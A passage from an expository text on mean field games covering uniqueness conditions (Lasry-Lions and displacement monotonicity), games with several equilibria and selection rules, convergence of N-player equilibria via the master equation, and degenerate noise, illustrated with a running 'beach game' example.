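Schauder's fixed-point theorem then applies, which states that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Any such point is an equilibrium flow. The noise is needed because it makes the slope of u continuous in x, which gives every agent a well-defined velocity.

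The beach game with q = T = 1 has no equilibrium at β = 2 when the average starts at 1. This does not contradict the theorem, because the slope of the bathers' terminal cost, x − βm̄_T, is not bounded uniformly over all distributions. If a fence keeps the target c between −10 and 10, one round of best responses maps this interval continuously into itself. Some c must then map to itself, by Schauder's theorem in one dimension, and that c gives an equilibrium. For β = 2, it is c = 10.

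The theorem doesn't give a way to find an equilibrium or guarantee that there is only one, as the same fence shows. For β = −3 the only equilibrium is still at c = −0.6, but repeated best responses starting from 0 end up alternating between −10 and 10. For β = 3 there are now three equilibria, at −10, −3 and 10.

### Lasry-Lions monotonicity

The classical condition for uniqueness is that for any two distributions m₁ and m₂,

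∫ [F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)] (m₁ − m₂)(dx) ≥ 0,

and likewise for G. Places with more people under m₁ than under m₂ must on average be more expensive under m₁. A local coupling that increases with the density, such as log m, satisfies this at every point separately.

For nonlocal couplings, a dislike of crowds is not always enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose F(x, m) is the share of people within five metres of x. Under m₁, half of the population is at −4 and half at 4, and under m₂ everyone is at 0. At ±4, the share is ½ under m₁ and 1 under m₂. At 0, it is 1 under both. The integral is therefore −½, and the condition fails. The condition does hold if F instead weights other people by a Gaussian function of their distance from x. Cardaliaguet and Porretta give another class of couplings that satisfy it, built by applying an increasing function to a symmetrically weighted count of the people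 around each point and then averaging the result with the same weights.

### The proof of uniqueness

Suppose that the Hamiltonian is separable and that (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) are two solutions with the same initial distribution. Lasry and Lions's proof follows the quantity

I(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx.

Its time derivative is

I′ = ∫ ∂ₜ(u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx + ∫ (u₁ − u₂) ∂ₜ(m₁ − m₂) dx.

Write H₁ for H(x, Du₁), F₁ for F(x, m₁), and so on. The HJB equations give the first time derivative and the Fokker-Planck equations give the second. After integration by parts the two noise terms cancel, which leaves

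I′ = −∫ (F₁ − F₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx + ∫ (H₁ − H₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx − ∫ (Du₁ − Du₂)·(m₁ D_pH₁ − m₂ D_pH₂) dx.

Collecting the terms in H that contain m₁ and those that contain m₂ gives

I′ = −∫ (F₁ − F₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx
 − ∫ m₁ [ H₂ − H₁ − D_pH₁·(Du₂ − Du₁) ] dx
 − ∫ m₂ [ H₁ − H₂ − D_pH₂·(Du₁ − Du₂) ] dx.

Each square bracket is the height of H above one of its tangents, which is nonnegative because H is convex in p. For H = |p|²/2, both brackets equal ½|Du₁ − Du₂|². The first integral is nonnegative because F is monotone, so I is nonincreasing.

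At time 0 the two distributions coincide, so I(0) = 0. At the deadline,

I(T) = ∫ [G(x, m₁(T)) − G(x, m₂(T))] (m₁(T) − m₂(T)) dx ≥ 0,

because G is monotone. A quantity that starts at 0, never increases and does not end below 0 must be 0 throughout. All three integrals in I′ therefore vanish. If H is strictly convex, Du₁ = Du₂ wherever there are people, and with noise there are people everywhere after time 0. Both populations thus start from the same distribution and move with the same drift, so m₁ = m₂. The two HJB equations are then identical, and u₁ = u₂.

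One can also see the result by comparing strategies. Let α₁ and α₂ be the two equilibrium controls. Each is optimal against its own flow, so

J(α₁; m₁) ≤ J(α₂; m₁) and J(α₂; m₂) ≤ J(α₁; m₂).

An agent who uses α₁ has the distribution m₁ whichever flow she expects, because the flow does not affect her drift. Her effort cost does not depend on the flow either. When one adds the inequalities and moves everything to the left, the effort costs cancel, and what remains is

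∫₀ᵀ∫ (F₁ − F₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx dt + ∫ (G₁ − G₂)(m₁(T) − m₂(T)) dx ≤ 0.

By monotonicity this sum is also at least 0, so both inequalities are equalities. Then α₂ is also optimal against m₁, so α₁ = α₂ if the optimal control against m₁ is unique.

### Displacement monotonicity

Lasry-Lions monotonicity compares the numbers of people at a fixed place. Displacement monotonicity follows the people as they move. Let X₁ and X₂ be random positions with distributions m₁ and m₂, paired in any way. The condition on the terminal cost is

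E[ (D_xG(X₁, m₁) − D_xG(X₂, m₂))·(X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0.

For a separable Hamiltonian with effort cost |α|²/2, F must satisfy the same inequality. The name "displacement monotonicity" comes from displacement convexity in optimal transport, as Bansil, Mészáros and Mou explain in *Global Well-Posedness of Displacement Monotone Degenerate Mean Field Games Master Equations* (2023).

For this effort cost, the uniqueness proof resembles the previous one. Take one agent from each equilibrium, with the same starting point and the same noise, and let pᵢ be the slope Duᵢ at agent i's current position. Each agent moves with velocity −pᵢ. Differentiating the HJB equation shows that pᵢ changes on average at the rate −D_xF(Xᵢ, mᵢ). Therefore

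d/dt E[(p₁ − p₂)·(X₁ − X₂)] = −E|p₁ − p₂|² − E[(D_xF(X₁, m₁) − D_xF(X₂, m₂))·(X₁ − X₂)].

The expectation on the left starts at 0, cannot increase, and is at least 0 at the deadline by the condition on G. So p₁ = p₂ at all times, and the two agents follow the same path.

Neither condition implies the other. If bathers want to finish halfway between the café and the centre of the crowd, their terminal cost is displacement monotone, but it violates Lasry-Lions monotonicity because it draws them towards the crowd. If pedestrians choose between two exits and ignore each other, F and G do not depend on m, so the Lasry-Lions condition holds trivially. But their terminal cost has a minimum at each exit and a maximum in between, so its slope does not always increase with x, and displacement monotonicity fails.

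### Non-separable Hamiltonians

The comparison of strategies fails when the crowd affects how an agent moves or how much effort movement takes. The same control then leads to a different distribution or a different effort cost when the expected flow changes, so the terms no longer cancel. The identity for I′ also gains extra terms, and their sign is not obvious.

In the congestion model, where walking costs (1 + m)|α|²/2, these terms turn out to be harmless. Let V₁ and V₂ be the velocities in the two equilibria at some point, and let a = 1 + m₁ and b = 1 + m₂. The contribution of this point to I′ is

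−½(a + b − 2)(a|V₁|² + b|V₂|²) + (2ab − a − b) V₁·V₂,

which is never positive when a and b are at least 1. With a monotone terminal cost, the equilibrium is therefore still unique. Lions's condition from his lectures of November 2010 is a general criterion for Hamiltonians that depend on the density at the agent's own position. If the congestion cost depends on an average over nearby people, the extra terms involve densities at different points, and one can no longer check the sign point by point.

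Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A Uniqueness Result for Finite-State Mean Field Games with Non-Separable Hamiltonian*, compensate for the extra terms with stronger monotonicity. In their model an agent jumps between d states, at rates that consist of her own control plus a term that depends on the population. If L_b measures how strongly this term reacts to the population, the equilibrium is unique when the running cost satisfies the Lasry-Lions inequality with a margin C_f, where

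C_f > d(d − 1)[9L_b² + 2L_b‖Δu‖],

and ‖Δu‖ is the largest difference in u between two states. For three states, L_b = 0.1 and ‖Δu‖ = 1, the margin has to exceed 1.74. The result holds for any horizon, but the simplest bound on ‖Δu‖ grows with T, so a longer game may need a larger margin. The population term must also stop reacting when any of the other states is empty, which excludes many natural models.

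Displacement monotonicity does not require separability. *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* (2021) introduced it as a condition on the whole function H(x, p, m) in order to solve the master equation. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) used it to prove existence and uniqueness for the mean field game system, for any horizon and even if the noise vanishes in some directions. For the master equation, Bansil and colleagues removed the agents' individual noise altogether. They point out that smooth solutions under Lasry-Lions monotonicity usually require separability and either noise in every direction or stronger convexity. *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends both monotonicity conditions to games in which agents also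 react to each other's controls.

Some games satisfy neither condition as written but satisfy one after a change of variables. *Hidden monotonicity and canonical transformations for mean field games and master equations* (2024) uses transformations from classical mechanics to replace H and G with another pair without affecting whether the master equation has a well-behaved solution. It also describes an anti-monotonicity condition by Chenchen Mou and Jianfeng Zhang, which reverses the usual requirement on the terminal cost and adds restrictions on H. So the equilibrium can also be unique when agents have a strong enough preference for being near one another.

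### Short horizons and impatient agents

A short horizon can make the equilibrium unique, because agents have little time to react to what they expect of the crowd. Building on a lecture Lions gave in January 2009, Bardi and Fischer (2017) prove this in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* without assuming monotonicity or even convexity of the Hamiltonian H. They do need H to be smooth, so that a small change in the slope of u changes the velocity only slightly. The same proof works for any horizon if the costs depend weakly enough on the distribution.

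In the beach game, one round of best responses multiplies errors in the target by βqT/(1 + qT). With q = 1 and T = 0.1, this factor is β/11, so the iteration converges for |β| < 11, compared with |β| < 2 for T = 1.

Agents with no deadline can be nearly indifferent to the distant future. In Cirant and Continelli (2026), *Uniqueness of Solutions to MFG Systems with Large Discount*, each agent minimises

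E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρs) [ L(X, α)/ρ + F(X, m(s)) ] ds.

As the discount rate ρ grows, agents care less about the future and the penalty on effort shrinks. The slope of the value function, multiplied by ρ, differs from the slope of the current cost F by at most a constant times 1/√ρ. The agents therefore behave almost like particles that respond only to the current distribution, whose equation of motion has a unique solution forward in time. Cirant and Continelli prove that the solution of the mean field game is also unique once ρ exceeds a threshold that does not depend on the strength of the noise. Their theorem covers solutions whose value functions have bounded slopes and curvatures, and they leave open whether others exist.

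### The criteria in the beach game

The terminal cost ½(x − βm̄_T)² allows a direct comparison of the conditions. In the Lasry-Lions integral, every term that depends only on x or only on the average cancels, which leaves

−β(m̄₁ − m̄₂)².

This is nonnegative for all pairs of distributions only if β ≤ 0. For displacement monotonicity, let Z = X₁ − X₂. The expectation is then

E[Z²] − β(E[Z])².

Since E[Z²] is at least (E[Z])², with equality when everyone moves by the same amount, the condition is β ≤ 1. The full comparison for q = T = 1 follows.

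| Condition | Holds for |
|---|---|
| Lasry-Lions monotonicity | β ≤ 0 |
| Displacement monotonicity | β ≤ 1 |
| Contraction | −2 < β < 2 |
| Exactly one equilibrium | every β except 2 |

Each of the three conditions is sufficient for uniqueness, but none is necessary. At β = −5, both monotonicity conditions hold although the loop diverges. At β = 1.5, only the contraction condition holds. At β = 3, all three fail, but there is still exactly one equilibrium.

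### Games with several equilibria

The beach game loses uniqueness at a single value of β because its equilibrium condition is linear. In Bardi and Fischer's examples, a speed limit makes the equilibrium condition nonlinear, and several equilibria exist for a whole range of parameters. In one example, agents choose velocities α between −1 and 1 to minimize a running penalty c₀α² for effort plus a penalty −m̄_T x at the deadline. If the average final position m̄_T is to the right of 0, the deadline penalty is lower the farther right an agent finishes, and likewise on the left.

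For c₀ = ½, the best velocity is m̄_T, cut off at ±1. If the average starts at 0, then m̄_T must equal T times this velocity.

| Horizon | Possible values of m̄_T |
|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0 |
| T = 1 | every number from −1 to 1 |
| T = 2 | −2, 0 and 2 |

There can be several equilibria even when the starting point is not symmetric. If T = 2 and the average starts at 0.5, it can end at −1.5, −0.5 or 2.5. If it starts further than 1 from 0, there is only one equilibrium.

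Without the effort cost, the Hamiltonian is |p|, which has a kink at 0. Agents then move at full speed whenever they expect the average to lean to one side, and the three equilibria exist for every horizon, however short. Bardi and Fischer conclude that the monotonicity conditions are close to sharp for a class of games that includes kinked Hamiltonians. For costs F = a·x·m̄ and G = b·x·m̄, the equilibrium is unique if a > 0 and b ≥ 0, but multiple equilibria exist in their examples if a ≤ 0 and b < 0. In the beach game, where H is smooth, a mild attraction to the crowd leaves the equilibrium unique.

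Neither a speed limit nor a kink is necessary for multiple equilibria. Averboukh and Mayorga (2026), in *Mean field game value multifunction*, construct an example on a circle of length 1 with noise ν = 1 and H = |p|²/2. They developed it from one that the AI model DeepSeek had found. There is no running cost besides effort, and the terminal cost is

G(x, m) = −2 log(1 + θ cos(2πx)),

where the strength θ of the attraction to x = 0 depends on how many people end up near there. For any given θ, a change of variables turns the HJB equation into a heat equation, so u and m have explicit formulas. Every equilibrium then corresponds to a solution of one scalar equation for θ. If people expect a strong attraction, more of them gather near 0, which makes the attraction strong. With 0.02 time units left, for instance, one can choose the dependence of θ on the crowd so that both θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8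 are equilibria from the same initial distribution.

Near the deadline this equilibrium is unique. Two equilibria can persist until a time ε before the deadline only if θ depends more sharply on the distribution, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1/ε.

### Choosing among equilibria

If a game has several equilibria, an agent who knows all the data still cannot tell which crowd behavior to expect. A selection rule is an extra criterion that picks one equilibrium. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (Graber, 2025) bases its rule on an idea of the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who kept only the equilibria that survive when players occasionally choose an action by mistake. In Graber's version, the mistakes are small random movements whose size goes to zero.

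In one example without noise, each agent at position x chooses a velocity α to minimize the integral of α²/2 over time plus σx at the deadline T, where σ is 1 if the agents' average position ends to the left of 0, and 0 otherwise. Agents move left at speed 1 if they expect σ = 1, and stand still if they expect σ = 0. If the average position m̄₀ starts between 0 and T, either expectation proves correct when all agents share it, so there are two equilibria.

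As a function of the horizon and the starting average, σ formally solves Burgers' equation, a standard model of shock waves. The two equilibria correspond to two characteristics, the lines that carry values of σ, that meet at the same point. Adding a little viscosity to Burgers' equation and letting it vanish gives the entropy solution, which has one value on each side of a shock. Here the shock is at m̄₀ = T/2. Under this selection rule, everyone walks left if the average starts below T/2 and stands still if it starts above. The rule does not select an equilibrium if the average starts exactly at T/2. Graber proves error estimates for the vanishing-noise limit in games where a single number determines the equilibrium. He also stresses that there is more than one possible selection rule, so choosing one is part of the modelling.

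Another approach is to keep only the equilibria that are limits of N-player equilibria as N grows. In the linear-quadratic potential games of Cecchin and Dianetti, these limits minimise the cost in a control problem for the average. For almost every starting average there is only one minimiser, so the limit is unique. If there are several minimisers and the game is symmetric, the limit can be random, and in their symmetric examples it equals each minimiser with equal probability.

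The beach game with target 3 tanh(m̄_T) lacks the running cost of their model, but one can apply the same criterion to it. If the average starts at 0, the control problem's cost of ending at m̄_T is

m̄_T² − 3 log cosh(m̄_T).

This is 0 at the equilibrium m̄_T = 0 and about −0.35 at the other two, ±1.29. The criterion therefore keeps the two mirror-image equilibria and rules out the one in which the average stays at the café. It also agrees with the entropy solution in Graber's example, where walking left has the lower potential exactly when m̄₀ < T/2.

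Cecchin and Dianetti obtain the same selection by adding common noise and letting it vanish. For general games with several equilibria, it is still largely unknown which ones are limits. An equilibrium that the rule excludes may still be an approximate equilibrium for a large finite population, so its exclusion does not show that agents would want to leave it.

Limits of N-player equilibria can also lie outside the set of mean field equilibria. In Graber's example with T = 1, suppose five players start at 2 and six at −1. In one equilibrium, the five walk to 1 and the six stay where they are. For each of the five, the other players' final positions add up to −2, so σ = 1. For each of the six, they add up to 0, so σ = 0. As N grows, half of the population ends at 1 and half at −1, and the two halves still face different values of σ, although everyone faces the same σ in the mean field game.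 Graber traces this to the jump in σ. If σ is a bounded and continuous function of the final distribution, such limits are mean field equilibria.

Stability is a less reliable criterion. Bociu, Nguyen and Roy (2025), in *Two-Point Boundary Value Problems for Quasi-Monotone Dynamical Systems*, describe a game without noise that has at least two stable equilibria. One of them is also minimal, meaning that at every time, each of its components is no larger than in any other solution.

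Sometimes only the value function needs selecting. Terai (2026), in *Remarks on Selection Problems for First-Order Discounted Mean Field Games*, considers long-run games without noise, such as one on a circular track of length 1 with running cost

α²/2 − π cos(2πx) + m(x).

In equilibrium, all agents stand still on one half of the track, with density π cos(2πx), and the other half is empty. The density and the average cost are unique. But on the empty half, Terai's weak notion of solution requires the value function to satisfy only an inequality, and many functions do. Adding a small discount rate and letting it go to zero selects one of them up to a constant. The selected function rises from both edges of the empty half towards the middle, and measures an agent's cost of walking back to the crowd from there.

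Averboukh and Mayorga keep all the equilibria instead of selecting one. They replace the master equation's function U(t, x, m), which assigns a single value to each time, position and distribution, with a map that assigns a set of possible value functions to each time and distribution. Such a map contains only equilibrium values if it is closed under limits, has the correct values at the deadline, and is consistent with equilibrium play over short time steps. These conditions can be checked without solving the game up to the deadline for each value.

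## What the limit says about games with finitely many players

Real populations are finite, so a mean field equilibrium is useful only if we can use it to draw conclusions about games with N players. Working top-down, from the limit to the finite game, Huang and colleagues showed in 2006 that the limiting strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium for large N, under fairly mild conditions. The bottom-up route, from the finite games to the limit, is much harder. It requires determining whether the Nash equilibria of the finite games approach a mean field equilibrium as N grows, which is called the convergence problem.

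### Using the limiting strategies in a finite crowd

Take the 2006 model, with N agents in K classes, and let every agent use the equilibrium control of her class. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent who switches to another rule lowers her expected cost by at most a constant times

N^(−1/2) + δ_N,

where δ_N is the largest gap between a class's share of the N agents and its share πₖ in the limit. If 55 of 100 people in a corridor are commuters and the agents expected half, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.05. When each person's class is random, δ_N is itself typically of order N^(−1/2). The theorem needs assumptions H0 to H6 and an equilibrium, but not the composite gain condition, so it also covers equilibria that repeated best responses would never find.

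The proof has three steps.

1. Replace the agents by independent copies whose drift contains the limiting flow, as in the coupling of interacting particles. An average over N independent copies differs from its expected value by about N^(−1/2), and wrong class shares add δ_N. The gaps between agents and copies feed back into the drifts, but by Gronwall's lemma they stay below a constant times N^(−1/2) + δ_N.
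2. Let one agent deviate. Her state enters everyone else's drift with weight 1/N, so no other agent's path changes by more than a constant times 1/N, whatever she does.
3. Compare her costs. The crowd around her is still close to the limiting flow, so she pays nearly what a representative agent would pay for the same deviation. That is at least the equilibrium cost, because the equilibrium control is optimal against this flow. Without the deviation she also pays nearly the equilibrium cost, so she can gain only the sum of the errors.

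The constants grow exponentially with T, as in the composite gain theorem, so for a long game the bound may be useful only when there are very many players.

The theorem covers only deviations to rules that use the agent's own state. An agent who sees everyone could do better in principle. For any fixed control α, the average of L(x, α, Xⱼ) over the crowd is close to its expected value, but she could pick the α for which it happens to be unusually low at that moment. Huang and colleagues rule this out when the other agents' states enter through separate factors,

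b(x, α, y) = b⁰(x, α)g⁰(y) + g¹(y),

with the same structure for L. The crowd then matters only through the averages of a few fixed functions, which are close to their limits whatever she does. Her possible gain still vanishes as N grows, though they state no rate for it. The smoothed congestion cost (1 + w(x − y))α²/2 does not have this structure, because w mixes the two positions.

In the beach game one can compute the gain exactly. Let each bather's target be β times the average final position of the other N − 1, with q = T = 1, noise ν = 1 and independent starting positions with mean 1 and variance 2. All of them use the limiting strategy and walk toward the fixed point c. A bather who sees only herself gains nothing by deviating, since the randomness of the others' average adds the same amount to her cost under every rule. A bather who sees everyone can notice that the crowd is drifting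 to one side and correct her target. Her best rule saves

β²/(4(N − 1)).

For β = 0.5 and 51 bathers, the gain is 0.00125, compared with an expected cost of about 1.31. The gain shrinks like 1/N in this example, faster than the general bound.

When costs depend on the distribution through more than averages, the error also depends on the dimension. In the version that Cardaliaguet and Porretta prove, the error is the typical distance between N random draws and the distribution they come from. As N grows, this distance shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions.

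Most of these guarantees average the expected gain over starting positions. An average gain of 0.01 could mean that one agent in a hundred gains 1. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, prove bounds that hold for every player and every starting position. Their proof requires the data to be Lipschitz in the distribution under a distance that counts every gap above 1 as 1. Under the more usual Lipschitz condition, their bound covers all players who start within N^δ of the origin, a region that grows with the population.

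An approximate equilibrium can still be an odd prediction, as in the beach game at β = 3. With 51 bathers, nobody can reduce their cost of about 5.3 by more than 0.045 by leaving the mean field equilibrium. Yet the game is not asymptotically solvable, so the equilibria in which bathers observe each other do not converge as N grows.

### Why the reverse direction is harder

In a Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies, the other players' rules stay fixed when one player deviates, but their actions may change because they see where she goes. The definition allows all of them to react strongly to a single player. If everyone walked left whenever player 1 did, her choice would move the whole distribution, and she could not take the flow as given.

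In the Nash system from the first section, these reactions appear in the sum

Σ_{j≠i} D_pH(xⱼ, Dⱼvⱼ)·Dⱼvᵢ,

where Dⱼvᵢ measures how much player i's cost depends on player j's position. The sum has N − 1 terms, so one would like each Dⱼvᵢ to be of order 1/N. Cardaliaguet (2016), in *Mean field games: the master equation and the mean field limit*, explains that outside special cases such as short horizons, the equations directly give only a bound on the size of vᵢ and none on these derivatives.

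The difficulty disappears if players cannot react to one another. In the convergence theorem of Lasry and Lions's first note, players have long-run average costs and observe only their own positions. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (Fischer, 2017) proves a similar theorem for games with a fixed end time. The players use open-loop strategies, in which each action depends only on the starting positions and the noise up to that time, so the others' actions don't change if one player deviates.

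Fischer tracks the empirical distribution of the players' paths, controls and noises as N grows. Under a mild bound on the controls, this distribution converges along subsequences, and the limit describes agents who follow a controlled McKean-Vlasov equation. If the limiting measure flow is deterministic, it is a mean field equilibrium. Otherwise, some other control would do better against this flow. One could write that control as a function of a player's own starting point and noise and give it to a single player in the finite game, who for large N would gain more than the equilibrium allows. The argument also works for approximate equilibria and even for players without noise.

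However, the limiting flow need not be deterministic. In the game of Bardi and Fischer with speed limit 1 and T = 2, there are mean field equilibria in which the average position starts at 0 and ends at −2, 0 or 2. With finitely many players, everyone could instead stand still until t = ½, check which way the noise has just pushed player 1, and then walk in that direction at full speed. Standing still is optimal at first because the final average is equally likely to be positive or negative, and walking with the crowd is optimal afterwards. The average ends near −1.5 or 1.5. Neither path is a mean field equilibrium, since players who knew the outcome in advance would have started walking at once. Daniel Lacker introduced a weaker notion of equilibrium that allows such random flows, and used it to characterise all limits of open-loop equilibria.

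### The master equation

For players who do watch each other, the proof goes through Lions's master equation for U(t, x, m), the lowest remaining cost of an agent at x in a population m. For a separable Hamiltonian and no common noise, it reads

−∂ₜU − νΔₓU + H(x, DₓU) − ν ∫ div_y D_mU(t, x, m, y) m(dy)
 + ∫ D_mU(t, x, m, y)·D_pH(y, DₓU(t, y, m)) m(dy) = F(x, m),

with U(T, x, m) = G(x, m).

The measure derivative D_mU(t, x, m, y) is a vector describing how the cost U of an agent at x changes when the agents at y move a little. If a small share s of the population moves from y to y + h, then U changes by about s D_mU·h. Player j makes up 1/(N − 1) of the population that player i faces, so Dⱼvᵢ should be about D_mU/(N − 1). This is the bound of order 1/N that the Nash system alone does not provide.

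Without the two integrals, the master equation would be the HJB equation for a population that never changes. The integrals add the effect of the population's movement on the agent's future cost. The first comes from the other agents' noise. The second comes from their chosen velocity −D_pH and is the limit of the sum over j in the Nash system.

The beach game has an explicit solution. For q = T = 1,

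U(t, x, m) = (x − c)²/(2(2 − t)) + ν log(2 − t), where c = βm̄/(1 + (1 − β)(1 − t)).

U depends on the population only through its average m̄, so D_mU is the same for every y. At time 0 with β = 0.5 and m̄ = 1, it equals −1/9 for a bather at x = 1. If everyone else moved 0.1 to the right, the target would come closer and her cost U would fall by about 0.011. If only one of 50 others did so, it would fall by about 0.0002.

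For β = 3 the denominator of c is 2t − 1, which is zero at t = ½, so U blows up there. The mean field game system still has exactly one solution starting from time 0, but the master equation has no smooth solution on the whole interval, because such a solution must be defined for every population at every time. The master equation has a smooth solution on the whole interval if and only if β < 2, the same condition under which the game is asymptotically solvable.

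### The convergence theorem of 2015

Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved that the master equation has a unique smooth solution U on a periodic domain when F and G are smooth and monotone in the sense of Lasry and Lions. To construct U, they solve the mean field game system for each starting time t₀ and distribution m₀, and set U(t₀, x, m₀) = u(t₀, x). Monotonicity makes the system's solution unique and ensures that a small change in m₀ changes u only slightly, which makes U smooth.

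To compare U with the finite game, we define uᵢ = U(t, xᵢ, m^{N−1}), where m^{N−1} is the empirical distribution of the other players. These functions satisfy the Nash system up to an error of order 1/N. One source of error is that the distributions for players i and j differ slightly, because each excludes that player's own state. This changes each of the N − 1 terms in the sum over j by order 1/N², which adds up to an error of order 1/N.

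The remaining step is to show that vᵢ is close to uᵢ. Cardaliaguet and colleagues follow both functions along the players' equilibrium paths, where the troublesome sum becomes part of the rate of change and no longer needs a separate bound. The smoothness of U and the players' individual noise then give

|vᵢ(t, x₁, …, x_N) − U(t, xᵢ, m^N)| ≤ C/N

for every configuration of the players. On average, a player's path also stays within C/N of the path she would follow by using uᵢ in place of vᵢ. The theorem extends to common noise.

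Comparing the finite game with the mean field game that starts from m₀ adds a sampling error, because fifty random starting positions do not reproduce m₀ exactly. The difference between vᵢ and u, averaged over the other players' starting positions, has a bound of the same order as the one for the interacting particles in the first section, for example N^(−1/3) in three dimensions.

Lions's method for local couplings, averaging the crowd over a small neighbourhood, also works with N players. Cardaliaguet describes a result in which the neighbourhood's radius shrinks as N grows. The value functions converge to those of the game with a local coupling, but only if the radius shrinks very slowly. In the plane it has to shrink more slowly than N^(−1/18), so if the number of pedestrians grows by a factor of a million, the radius can shrink only by a factor of about 2.

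### Without a unique equilibrium

When the mean field game has several equilibria, the master equation has no smooth solution and this proof fails. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, study a case simple enough to analyse anyway. Each player is in state −1 or 1 and chooses the rate a at which she switches, at a running cost of a²/2. Her terminal cost is −m̄x, where x is her state and m̄ is the average state of the players, so she wants to end in the same state as the majority.

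Let M be the average state at the deadline. Solving the two equations of the mean field game for a positive M leaves

(1 − M)(1 + MT)² = 1 − m̄₀,

and for a negative M the same equation holds with the signs of M and m̄₀ reversed. With T = 2 and 60 per cent of the players in state 1 at the start, there are three equilibria, in which about 95, 47 and 8 per cent end in state 1.

For each N, the finite game has only one Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies. As N grows, this equilibrium converges to the mean field equilibrium with 95 per cent, in which the initial majority grows. The value functions converge to the entropy solution of the master equation, as in the selection rules of the previous section, and this limit jumps where the two states have equal shares. The other two mean field equilibria still give approximate Nash equilibria of the finite game when N is large.

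Conversely, Cecchin and colleagues point to examples with a single mean field equilibrium but several feedback equilibria for each number of players N, some of which do not converge to the mean field equilibrium. Players in these examples choose from a finite set of actions, so a small change in the value function can change an action abruptly.

Lacker proved a more general result without assuming uniqueness. If noise acts on every player in every direction, every limit of feedback equilibria is an equilibrium in his weaker sense, where the flow may be random.

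### What players can learn about each other

Lacker's theorem holds even if players remember everyone's past positions. Cardaliaguet and Porretta attribute this to the noise, which keeps players from telling whether someone deviated or was moved by chance. On average, a single deviation therefore barely changes the distribution. If players could observe each other's controls, they could detect a deviator at once and punish her, and the theorem would fail.

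Over an infinite horizon, players can learn enough from positions alone. This explains the example of Cardaliaguet and Rainer, in which a game with one mean field equilibrium has many limiting payoffs. Their players minimise the long-run average of L(x, α) + F(m), where F is the same for everyone, wherever they are. For example, the players could be people on a circular path, a quarter of which crosses a flower bed with slightly blurred edges. L is α²/2, the effort of moving, and F is the share of the others standing on the flowers. Nobody can noticeably affect this share, so in the mean field equilibrium nobody makes an effort, noise spreads people evenly, and each person's long-run average is 0.25.

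Players who remember past positions can agree to keep off the flowers. If someone's positions over a long period do not fit the agreement, the others punish her by crowding onto the flower bed, which pushes her cost toward 1. Detecting a deviation may take a long time, but a finite delay does not affect an average over infinite time. The same threat can also sustain bad agreements. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that every cost from the planner's optimum (here somewhat below 0.25) up to, but not including, the punishment level (here 1) is a limit of approximate equilibrium costs. They leave open what happens in long-run games when players respond only to current positions.

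### Rates for non-separable games

The 2015 theorem requires a separable Hamiltonian and Lasry-Lions monotonicity. Jackson and Mészáros (2025), in *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games of controls*, prove convergence rates for non-separable Hamiltonians in games where agents also react to each other's controls. Earlier results on rates for such games required short horizons or strongly stabilising drifts.

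Each player in the finite game has a counterpart in the limit with the same starting point and noise. For open-loop equilibria, the mean squared distance between the two is at most of order N^(−1/2) in up to three dimensions and N^(−2/d) in d > 4 dimensions. In three dimensions, the typical distance is therefore at most of order N^(−1/4), and halving this bound takes 16 times as many players.

Jackson and Mészáros then bound the difference between the open-loop and feedback equilibria of the same finite game, assuming that the Nash system has a sufficiently regular solution. The mean squared distance between a player's paths in the two equilibria is at most of order 1/N², so observing the other players changes her path by at most about 1/N. In these games, players' reactions to one another, which made the convergence problem hard, have a smaller effect than the bound on the sampling error.

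Their main condition is a relaxed form of displacement monotonicity,

C_α > T·C_G + ½T²·C_L,

where C_α measures how convex the cost of effort is, and C_G and C_L measure how far the terminal and running costs are from being displacement monotone. A violation therefore does less harm over a short horizon. In the beach game with q = 1 and β above 1, C_α is 1, C_G is β − 1 and C_L is 0, so the condition is β < 1 + 1/T. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it requires the terminal cost to have a bounded derivative in the distribution. But the condition gives exactly the critical value of β beyond which the master equation has no smooth solution on the whole interval.

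## What fails when agent dynamics are general

Most of the theorems so far assume that noise of fixed strength pushes each agent in every direction, that exactly one control is best at each moment, that agents react only to each other's positions, and that their noises are independent. Vehicles, phones and firms usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

A game can be hard to solve in three senses. First, it may have no closed-form solution. The beach game with the current −X³ has none, but for β ≤ 0 it still has at most one equilibrium, by Lasry and Lions's argument, and numerical methods can approximate it. Second, there may be no guarantee that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique, or that the value function is smooth enough to define a control. Even the original beach game, which has explicit formulas throughout, has no equilibrium at β = 2. Third, the drift b in the equations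 may be unknown.

### Noise that misses some directions

Consider a corridor with exits at x = −1 and x = 1. The crowd jostles a pedestrian sideways but not lengthwise, so her position (X, Y) follows

dX = α dt, dY = √(2ν) dB.

She pays α²/2 for effort and, at the deadline, half the squared distance to the nearer exit. If she ignores the others, her value function is

u(t, x) = (1 − |x|)² / (2(1 + T − t)).

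The noise doesn't affect it, because moving sideways brings her no closer to an exit. So u has the same kink at the midpoint as in the game without noise, and the optimal velocity and the drift in the Fokker-Planck equation are undefined there. If a group of people starts exactly there, the equations don't determine how the group splits.

Cardaliaguet, Seeger and Souganidis (2022) explain in *Mean field games with common noise and degenerate idiosyncratic noise* that partial noise can be more awkward than none. Without noise, one can require the HJB equation to hold at almost every point, but partial noise adds second derivatives of u, which need not be functions when u has kinks. Partial noise also lets distant costs affect u immediately, so proofs that work within a bounded region fail. The paper instead treats the equation as an identity between measures and relies on an upper bound on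 the second derivatives of u, as in the noiseless limit of Lasry and Lions.

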